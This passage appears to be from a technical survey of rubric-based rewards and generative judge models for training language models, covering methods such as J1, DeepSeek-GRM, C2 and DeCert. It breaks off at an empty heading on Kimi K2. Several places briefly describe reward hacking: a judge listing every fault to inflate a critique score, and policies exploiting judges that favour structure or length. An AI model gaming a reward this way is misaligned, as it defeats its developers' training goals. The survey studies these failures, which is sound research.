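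In recursive rubric decomposition, a model writes an initial rubric after reading eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. One filter discards any criterion that favours the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over that of GPT-4o, and another removes near-duplicates. The process repeats until 15 proposals have been rejected, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 to about 20 criteria. Finally, the method sets the weights so that strongly correlated criteria don't count several times over.

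The correlation-based weights account for little of the improvement. GPT-4o reached 70.0 per cent on JudgeBench with equal weights and 72.4 with weights chosen by a language model, three pairs short of the best result. The sample answers mattered much more. When all of them came from GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 62.3 per cent. JudgeBench questions often have a correct solution, so some of the gain may come from Gemini solving problems that GPT-4o could not, and the rubric passing those solutions to the judge. This is a less likely explanation for the 6.6-point gain on PPE.

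The team also used these rubrics as a training reward. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with simpler rubrics. But each method was scored on its own rubric, so the comparison is weak evidence about quality. The results on the hard subset of HealthBench are better evidence because physicians wrote the criteria, and the policy gained 5.5 points on accuracy and 12.5 on completeness.

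### A collection of 110,000 rubrics

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas on a much larger scale in *RubricHub*. Their collection, built at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, has about 110,000 prompts with rubrics. Medicine and science each make up 27 per cent of the prompts, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and chat. Medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each, so these two domains alone contain at least 1.4 million criteria, nearly thirty times as many as HealthBench.

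The pipeline has three stages. First, a model writes criteria using a list of principles for good rubrics and an answer to the prompt. The answer is meant to keep the criteria specific. Next, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each propose a rubric, and a model merges them and resolves conflicts. Last, a model compares two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, if a rubric already checks that code is correct, the model might add a criterion that the code handle an edge case in linear time.

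To measure each stage, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline:

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no special instructions | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and an answer to work from | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria added | 66.2 | 79.5 |

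The first refinement needs no extra models and produced more than half of the HealthBench gain. Rewriting the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts had a larger effect, raising the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1 with the prompts unchanged.

Adding criteria with negative weights lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had also found no benefit from pitfall criteria, though most of theirs had positive weights.

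After fine-tuning on selected answers followed by reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. This does not show that it is better at medicine, because it was trained on medical rubrics, which HealthBench also uses for grading, and so had practised being thorough in the way such rubrics reward. On GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have known answers, it scored 58.5 against GPT-5's 85.7.

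### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria that only the best answers meet: a grader's errors among the best answers cause most of the harm in training. The paper came from Scale AI and two universities and appeared at ICLR in 2026.

Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of strength β. The trained policy gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Define an answer's true quality as its percentile rank among the starting policy's answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose the grader only shuffles the scores, so that they too are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the true quality of the answer with score u. Then

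average quality after training = ∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

This average is also the probability that the trained policy beats the starting policy. The KL divergence between the two policies depends only on β, so at a given β, graders with different errors move the policy equally far.

With β = 0.1, the highest-scoring answer gets about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest-scoring one. A perfect grader then produces a policy that wins 90 per cent of comparisons. The policy still wins 89.8 per cent if the grader exactly reverses the order of the worse half of the answers, but only 60 per cent if it reverses the better half.

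The model assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out some common errors, such as a grader preferring the longer of two equally good answers. It also excludes ties, which rubrics often produce among good answers. The theorem explains why developers should care about the top of the scale, but it can't predict how a particular rubric will fail there.

One method refines a rubric so that it better separates the best answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. The software then uses it to score a pool of answers from strong models and picks the two highest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds or rewrites criteria to capture what distinguishes them, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging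 to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different versions of this procedure. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse pool held 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. GPT-4.1 compared each trained policy with Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model:

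| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. Zhang and colleagues followed the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton here so that differences between two graders' preferences would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The score also rose on HealthBench, which provides an outside check. Fine-tuning on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a score of only 0.300, so training with the rubrics improved the policy more than imitating similar answers did.

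The rubrics also became more accurate on pairs of strong answers, where the theory says accuracy matters. The initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40.3 per cent of these pairs, and the rubric refined on four great pairs agreed on 49.2 per cent. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted ties as errors. In Shen and colleagues' test on human preferences, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate with rubrics from this procedure (66.4 per cent) than with no rubrics (67.1 per cent).

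In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined in both win rate and benchmark scores. Refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

### Criteria revised during training

A developer who writes a rubric in advance has to guess what the policy will do, and the policy changes during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria as training proceeds. While Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trains with GRPO, o3-mini extracts new criteria from eight pairwise comparisons of answers. The resulting policies outscored those trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall rating. The evaluation rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so the higher scores could not have come merely from testing the policies on criteria that only they had trained on.

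*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that change during training for research reports. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, searches the web and scientific papers before it writes. A rubric writer with no search tool would have to rely on facts learned in its own training, so the software first runs a search on each prompt and passes the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria. These initial criteria stay in use throughout the policy's training.

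At each training step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's answers to the prompt, along with the searches used to produce them, and proposes new positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or facts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria penalise unwanted behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which can raise the policy's citation precision.

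To keep the rubric from growing without limit, the software drops every added criterion on which all current answers score the same, then keeps only those with the largest spread of scores. Dropping the criteria with identical scores doesn't change the current GRPO update. But it removes criteria that no answer meets as well as those that every answer meets, and the policy can return to an unwanted behavior once the criterion against it is gone.

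Shao and colleagues first compared fixed rubrics over 500 training steps. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric, to 55.6 with prompt-specific rubrics written without search, and to 56.7 with rubrics written with search. Almost all of the improvement came from one benchmark of scientific questions. With the search-based rubrics, scores on the other three changed by +0.4, −1.7 and −0.1 points. In a longer comparison, evolving rubrics added up to 2 points over search-based ones alone, and the gap widened as training went on.

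The full reinforcement learning run took 27,000 GPU hours and raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains on all four benchmarks. The evolving rubrics cannot account for most of that improvement, because their effect in the direct comparison was too small. The method doesn't depend on a strong rubric writer. After 1,000 steps, a run in which Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged the criteria averaged 58.3, against 59.6 with the GPT models.

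Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a method for short fiction that needs fewer resources. They write the whole rubric in advance but introduce one criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the policy's stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward is its weighted share of wins.

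The policy was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of about 75 per cent against the starting model, whereas a policy trained on a fixed rubric levelled off between 55 and 65 per cent. Human readers preferred the new policy's stories 70.5 per cent of the time. Since the method also replaces absolute scores with pairwise comparisons, the staggered criteria may account for only part of the improvement.

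*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) revises the wording of criteria as well as their weights. It opens with the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but an answer that only noted regional differences still got the credit. To test how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and removed the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still marked 82.0 per cent as meeting the criterion, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 69.8 per cent.

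Loose wording is partly to blame for the mistake. A judge is more likely to make it with "considers the patient's location" than with "asks for the patient's location", which names something the judge can look for. After each stage of training, a model uses the policy's recent answers to propose clearer wording. The software accepts a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to reference judgments on held-out cases. Without these checks, the criteria could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

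The weights change too. The software groups criteria by importance and by how they depend on the facts in the prompt, then updates each group's adjustment τ:

new τ = old τ + η × (group's failure rate − mean failure rate), with weight = base weight × exp(τ)

If η = 1 and the mean failure rate is 40 per cent, a group that the policy fails 60 per cent of the time gains about 22 per cent in weight. Limits on τ stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one of the same kind.

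The complete method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points over GRPO with a fixed judge, but gained only 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hard subset of HealthBench. Besides revising the criteria, the method uses stricter scoring, altered versions of the prompts and a reward for responses that a small model can use to answer factual questions. That reward resembles the PubMedQA task, so the revised criteria may have contributed little to the larger gain.

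### Training the rubric writer

All these rubric writers are general-purpose models following instructions. Xu and colleagues instead train a model to write rubrics, using pairs of answers with a known human preference. In their method, Rubric-ARM, the writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone, and the judge uses it to choose between the two answers. The rubric's reward is 1 if the judge picks the answer that people preferred, and 0 otherwise.

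The judge learns from the same signal, so if both models change at once, it is unclear whether the rubric or the judge caused a failure. The researchers therefore train one model at a time while freezing the other, starting with the judge. They show that, under an assumption about update size, training the writer early produces noisier updates because different rubrics pull it in different directions.

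Both models start from Qwen3-8B. Without further training, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 per cent across the ten tests when instructed to write rubrics and judge with them. Rubric-RM, an earlier system whose writer and judge learned only by imitating example rubrics and judgments, averaged 70.1. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, slightly above the 74.0 of a reasoning judge four times its size. Imitation thus accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model, and reinforcement learning for roughly the last five points.

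Even a trained writer sometimes produces a bad rubric, which the judge would then follow. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured the damage on 300 difficult answer pairs. They had GPT-5 sort model-written rubrics into good and bad ones, then gave them to two small judges:

| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
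| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the difference in the test results comes from the grading itself. Still, the average hides the problem with random rubrics, which seem harmless because the helpful and misleading ones cancel out.

C2 trains the judge to distrust bad rubrics. For each answer pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the software measures how each one changes the judge's margin:

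m = log P(judge picks the preferred answer) − log P(judge picks the other answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if m is positive and larger with it than without a rubric, and as misleading if m is negative and smaller. The most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair become training data, from which the writer learns by DPO. The judge learns by GRPO to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. In use, the judge ignores any rubric it labels misleading and compares the answers without one.

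Across four benchmarks, this raised the Qwen3-8B judge's average accuracy from 74.7 to 78.5 per cent, about the same as with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model (78.4). The Tulu judge improved from 55.0 to 58.3, far below the 70.4 it reached with the larger model's rubrics. C2 can therefore replace a stronger rubric writer only when the base model is already good. C2's rubric writer also needs to read both answers first, so every comparison needs a new rubric, whereas one Rubric-ARM rubric can be used for all the answers to a prompt.

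Both methods again depend on the preference data that rubrics were supposed to make unnecessary. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, a criterion requiring extensive detail would lead the judge to agree with them and would be rewarded, whether or not the detail is useful.

### What makes a criterion usable

The advice on individual criteria is much the same whoever writes the rubric. Chen and colleagues want different graders to reach the same verdict on each item, and Zhang and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4.1 illustrate this standard.

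A criterion should be specific enough to have a yes-or-no answer. "The response must be accurate" is too vague, because the judge has to decide what accuracy involves for this prompt and may decide differently for the next answer. A criterion should also cover only one thing. If it requires an answer to identify George Washington as the first US president and to say that he served two terms, the judge has no correct verdict for an answer that does only the first.

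When criteria are independent, one mistake isn't counted more than once. Suppose a medical rubric has separate criteria for naming the right diagnosis, explaining it and recommending its usual treatment. An answer with the wrong diagnosis fails all three, so the diagnosis in effect gets triple the weight, which no one intended. Such overlaps are harder to avoid in longer rubrics. Li and colleagues advise 3 to 25 criteria per rubric, yet their own medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

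Finally, the judge should be able to check the criterion from the answer's text without looking anything up. "Mentions the capital of Canada" tests the judge's knowledge as well as the policy's, so the criterion should name Ottawa. This makes grading easier for a small judge, but it makes the rubric writer responsible for the facts. If the writer names Toronto instead, the judge will mark every correct answer wrong, and training will teach the policy the error.

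## Generative reward models: judges that reason before they score

A rubric affects the policy only through the judge that applies it. Because a generative reward model outputs its judgement as text, the training software has to convert each verdict into a number, which it can do in several ways.

### From a written verdict to a number

The simplest way to extract the score is to parse the judge's text. The prompt specifies a fixed format for the end of the output, and a program searches for it. One grading prompt in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) requires a score from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, which a program can find however much text comes before it. The judge that Shao and colleagues used scores research reports 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.

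A parsed verdict doesn't show how close the judge came to a different one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, and software can read these probabilities. Suppose the judge is asked whether an answer names the right follow-up test, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.76 and "no" a probability of 0.19, with the rest spread over other tokens. Parsing the most likely word gives a reward of 1. Using the two probabilities instead gives a reward of 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.19) = 0.80.

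On a numerical scale, the equivalent is the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times its probability. Here are two answers that a judge grades from 1 to 5:

| Answer | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |

Parsing gives A and B the same score, so GRPO could not learn to prefer A. The expected score's finer scale separates them, but GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences of 0.01 between equally good answers.

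When a judge reasons before it scores, the probability of "yes" reflects only the one line of reasoning it wrote. If it writes that the answer never mentions a test, the probability drops almost to zero, even if a second attempt would have found the test in the last paragraph. To allow for this, the software can sample several judgements and average their probabilities. If three attempts give 0.97, 0.94 and 0.04, the reward is 0.65.

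Averaging parsed scores also works, and it needs no access to the judge's probabilities. If single scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 2. But sampling cannot remove an error that the judge makes every time, and majority voting can even lower accuracy on a hard pair. With three independent votes, a judge that picks the better answer 60 per cent of the time improves to 65 per cent, but one that picks it 40 per cent of the time drops to 35 per cent.

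Voting helps a little on most tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests the model as a judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. Six votes raised its score from 87.0 to 89.6. The score rose by nearly five points on reasoning questions but did not improve on easy chat questions, where it was already 96.9.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

A pointwise judge that gives overall scores needs one call per answer. A pairwise judge that compares every pair in a group of 16 answers needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if it sees each pair in both orders. A double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after its second loss, needs only 30 or 31. An answer's reward then depends on its wins, which don't measure how good the whole group is, but GRPO discards that information anyway.

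Pointwise judges often give two good answers the same score. Pairwise judges have to choose, but their choice may depend on which answer comes first. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta measured this effect in *J1* (2025). On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B was right 67.4 per cent of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3 per cent, worse than chance, with the order reversed. Testing only one order would therefore have given a misleading estimate of its accuracy. It picked the better answer in both orders for only 32.3 per cent of pairs.

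### Training a judge on pairs with a known winner

The first judges were general-purpose models with a grading prompt. By 2023, researchers were also training judges, such as Prometheus and JudgeLM, on written critiques. In 2024, *Generative Verifiers* trained a model to reason about a solution and then say whether it was correct, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. *Generative Reward Models* used DPO to favour reasoning that ended in the right preference over reasoning that ended in the wrong one.

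In 2025 several groups turned to reinforcement learning, in which the judge keeps producing new judgements and learns from those that turn out right. This requires verdicts that a program can check, so Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of answers in which they knew beforehand which answer was better. In 5,000 of the pairs, the prompt is a maths problem and the worse answer is a solution with the wrong result. The other 17,000 use real chat prompts. For these, a language model writes a distorted version of the prompt and answers that version, and its answer serves as the worse answer to the original prompt.

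Choosing between two answers thus becomes an RLVR task. The judge writes its reasoning and names a winner, and it gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. GRPO reinforces the whole text, including the reasoning. The resulting judges list criteria, write their own reference answer and check both answers against it, in about 500 tokens. At that length, comparing all 120 pairs in a group of 16 answers would take about 60,000 tokens for a single prompt, whereas a scalar reward model generates no tokens.

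The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two parts of PPE, one with human preferences and one with answers that are objectively right or wrong, and on JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders:

| Judge | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| J1, trained from it | 60.3 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
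| J1, trained from it | 66.3 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.0 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

Training clearly improved both models at recognising correct answers, but the larger one gained only 0.4 points on human preferences. The synthetic pairs may be the reason. Careful reading can reveal that an answer to a distorted prompt doesn't address the original one, but people comparing two relevant answers often choose by taste.

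Reinforcement learning also did better than DPO on the same pairs. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from Meta that used DPO, scored 54.1 on all of PPE at 8 billion parameters, while J1 scored 59.8. At 70 billion parameters the gap was smaller, with EvalPlanner at 67.9 and J1 at 69.6.

To reduce order effects, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of a pair into the same training batch. They also tried a stricter reward, which pays 1 only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer earns half the possible reward under the ordinary rule and nothing under the strict one. They also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and it gets the reward if the better answer has the higher score, so nobody has to decide what a 7 means. The results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on the correctness part of PPE were:

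| Judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each pair in one order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Pairwise, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Pairwise, strict reward | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Showing both orders had almost no effect on the flips here, whereas the strict reward cut them by a fifth. J1's main results still match the version without the strict reward, which was slightly more accurate in a single order (59.2 per cent against 58.4).

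Much of pointwise grading's large lead in this table comes from how the results are counted. Each tie counts as an error for the pointwise judge. If its ties were broken at random, it would score about 58.5 per cent, almost exactly what the pairwise judge achieves when it sees the answers in a single order. So the two judges find the better answer about equally often. When the pointwise judge can't tell which answer is better, it gives a tie, whereas the pairwise judge gives a confident verdict that depends on the order. A tie is the safer failure for training because it doesn't push the policy in a random direction.

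### Principles written for each prompt

J1 sets out its criteria as part of its general reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM, which researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University described in April 2025, makes this a separate step. Each time it grades, the judge first writes principles for the prompt, which serve as its rubric. It then critiques the answers against those principles and gives each answer a score. For a question about a medicine, the principles might be accuracy about side effects and clear advice on when to see a doctor. Reinforcement learning trains the judge to write principles and critiques that lead to the right scores.

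This makes repeated sampling more useful. Each sample may produce different principles, so a quality missing from one judgement can still count in another. The final score is the sum of the scores across samples. Before they are added, a separate scalar model called the meta reward model rates the judgements so that poor ones can be excluded.

According to figures collected by Whitehouse and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 62.2 on PPE with one sample and 65.2 with 32 samples and the meta reward model. Its score on instruction following rose by more than ten points. However, a scalar reward model of the same size from the same team scored higher on PPE, at 67.5, without generating principles or any other text.

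Whitehouse and colleagues present J1 as better than DeepSeek-GRM with a tenth of the data. The J1 model that outscores DeepSeek-GRM has 70 billion parameters, and its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 65.8 before any training as a judge. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.8, below DeepSeek-GRM. Because the starting models differ so much, the comparison can't show which training method is better.

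### Judges in DeepSeek's own models

DeepSeek was already using its models as judges before that paper. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, describes using V3's own judgments of answers to open-ended questions, combined by voting, as feedback for its training.

For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models entirely with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles so that its reasoning ability also helps it grade. DeepSeek uses this method while training specialist models for separate domains. The final model then learns from the specialists by distillation, imitating their output probabilities on text it has written itself.

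DeepSeek's developers say this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. They give no measurements with the description, so it is evidence that a leading developer relies on such judges, but not that these judges work better than what they replaced. There is also an obvious risk that the model will reward its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that two drugs are safe together, it will recommend the combination when answering and approve that answer when judging. Moonshot AI accepted a similar risk earlier with Kimi K2, which also grades its own answers.

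### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

J1 and DeepSeek-GRM both learn from whether the final judgement is right. A correct judgement is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to a maths problem. A wrong derivation rarely produces the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge and a human annotator prefer the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution, but for different reasons. The judge declares both answers factually correct and prefers one because it is better structured. The annotator rejected the other because it contained historical errors.

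To find out how often this happens, the team at Alibaba compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which annotators explained their preferences. Flawed critiques accompanied 26 per cent of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on its verdicts. On maths problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid solutions.

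These percentages depend on what counts as flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the annotator's and passed it only if the two matched closely enough, so a judge that gave a different but equally good reason would have failed.

A judge's reasoning matters even though the policy is trained only on the score. A judge that has learned to prefer well-structured answers will be right only as long as structure and accuracy go together, and a policy optimised against it can improve the structure alone. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project, RationaleRM, which found that judges can score well on fixed sets of answer pairs, give flawed reasons and then perform poorly as a source of rewards.

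### Rewarding critiques that match human ones

Wang and colleagues reward the judge for its reasons as well as its verdict. Its reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ × m if the verdict is right, where m is 1 if the critique matches the human one and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the judge samples four judgements of a pair. Two are right for good reasons, one is right by luck and one is wrong. If only the verdict counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the lucky guess the same advantage as the two sound judgements, +0.58. With λ = 1, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0. The sound judgements now get +0.90, the lucky guess −0.30 and the wrong verdict −1.51.

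A language model also decides whether the judge's critique matches the human one. On a small sample of 49 judgements that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49 per cent of the time when asked only whether a critique was correct, and 86 per cent when it extracted the main points of both critiques and measured their overlap. The overlap measure, called F1, combines the share of human points that the judge found with the share of the judge's points that the human had made. Rewarding only the first share led to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise that share by listing every fault it can think of.

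Few preference datasets include written critiques, so a scalar model, MetaRM, predicts the critique reward for pairs without a human critique. MetaRM is updated as the judge's writing changes. Rewarding critiques only on pairs that had human ones produced a worse judge than using no critique reward at all.

With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter judge did better than a verdict-only version on all seven test sets. The paper reports an average gain of 3.2 points, from 61.6 to 64.8, but the seven scores it prints for the new judge average 63.4, a gain of 1.9 points. Scalar reward models of about this size did better still, with the best averaging 68.7. Only the 32-billion-parameter judge, at 73.0, scored higher than the best scalar model, which has 70 billion parameters and averaged 71.8.

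The researchers also used each of the two 7-billion-parameter judges to train a policy with GRPO for 100 steps, then had four other models, one of them also from Alibaba, compare the resulting policies. The policy trained with critique supervision won 52 per cent of comparisons and lost 39 per cent. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result. All four models preferred it, by margins of 5 to 23 points. A two-point gain in a judge's accuracy can apparently come with a larger gain in its usefulness for training. The extra grading lengthened each training step of the judge by 26 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 17 per cent at 32 billion.

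### Giving the judge's rubric to a second model

The method in *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, needs no human critiques. Its judge compares two answers to a question about images by writing a rubric, assessing both answers against it and naming a winner. However, the judge might choose a winner first and then write a rubric that favours it.

To check the rubric, the software passes it to a second model, the proxy, along with the question, the image and the two answers, but not the judge's assessment or verdict. The judge receives a reward of +1 or −1 for its own verdict, another +1 or −1 depending on whether the proxy picks the right answer, and 0.5 for the correct format. The proxy stays fixed during training, so the two models cannot drift towards an interpretation of rubrics that only they share.

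On VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of image questions, the proxy reward raised accuracy from 72.2 to 75.2 per cent. The effect was 0.3 points on a second benchmark and zero on a third. The rubrics also became slightly more useful to other models. An untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 36.9 per cent of the VL-RewardBench pairs right with rubrics it had written itself, 52.3 per cent with rubrics from a judge trained without the proxy, and 54.1 per cent with rubrics from the judge trained with it. Most of that improvement therefore came from ordinary training on verdicts.

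A proxy trained only to imitate good assessments worked better than one given further reinforcement learning on its verdicts (75.2 against 73.4 per cent). Qiu and colleagues suspect that the second proxy had learned to reach the right verdict without following the rubric, which is the fault it was supposed to detect.

Even a faithful proxy tests only whether a rubric leads to the preferred answer. If that answer happens to be shorter, a rubric that rewards brevity passes the test, even if brevity wasn't the reason for the preference.

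### Decision certificates

Sun and colleagues object to comparing a critique with a human reference, because a valid critique can differ from the reference and a similar one can rely on claims that the answers do not support. Their method, DeCert (October 2026), treats the judge's reasoning as a certificate for its verdict and scores it from 0 to 1 on three qualities.

Soundness measures whether the claims hold. A language model splits the reasoning into individual claims and records which claims depend on others, and a checking model tests each claim against the evidence cited for it. A conclusion can score no higher than the lowest-scoring claim it depends on.

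Coverage measures whether the judge's reasoning addresses the important issues. Another model reads the prompt and both answers, but not the judge's reasoning, and lists up to six important issues. The judge gets credit for each issue it addresses with a sound claim, and one vague remark can't count for several issues.

Decision support measures whether the verdict follows. Each criterion k has a weight w, and a comparison value d that runs from −1 (the other answer is better) to +1 (the chosen answer is better). If the reasoning does not establish a value, d could be anything in that range, and the method assumes the worst:

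decision support = (1 + lowest possible sum of w × d) / 2

For general prompts, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose the judge chooses answer A after showing that A is more correct and that the two answers follow the instructions equally well, but does not compare their completeness or clarity. The lowest possible sum is 0.30 + 0 − 0.25 − 0.15 = −0.10, which gives a score of 0.45, so the other answer could still be better overall. If the judge also shows that A is more complete, the lowest possible sum rises to 0.40 and the score to 0.70, and A is better overall even if the other answer is clearer.

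The certificate's quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63. The researchers sampled eight judgements for each pair of answers and ranked those with right verdicts above those with wrong ones, then by certificate quality within each group. They then trained 8-billion-parameter judges, first to imitate the best judgements and then with DPO on about 8,000 pairs of judgements. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both verdicts were right and only the quality of the reasons differed, so training on verdicts alone could not have used them.

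On RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle errors and differences of style, Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 per cent, compared with 73.5 after verdict-only training on the same data. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0, compared with 63.3. Both models also scored about 3.5 points higher on JudgeBench. The judges became less sensitive to the order of the responses, though the training did not directly reward this. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.9 per cent of pairs before training and 81.4 per cent after it.

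The reasons themselves improved, but from a low level. Conclusions that did not follow from the preceding reasoning fell from 21.5 to 3.3 per cent, but a quarter of the reasons still asserted that an answer was correct without citing any evidence. Agreement with human reasons, measured separately on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judge's reasons depend on the evidence. They changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs, for instance by removing an error, and checked whether the judge's reasoning changed with it. The Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9 per cent of cases, up from 64.5, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1 per cent, down from 34.0. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the written reasons produced the verdict. A judge could describe the edited answer correctly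 and still choose by length. The experiments test the judges only on pairs of answers, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on their verdicts would improve.

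## How Kimi K2 grades its own answers

Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. The policies that Gunjal, Li and Zhang and their colleagues trained on rubric rewards had 7 to 14 billion. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that mixes two kinds of reward. One comes from a large set of tasks that the developers call verifiable. The other, the self-critique rubric reward, covers creative writing and open-ended questions, for which K2 compares its own answers in pairs, guided by rubrics. The Kimi Team revised the report in February 2026 but did not change the printed rubrics or the description of either reward.

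### Judges among the verifiable tasks

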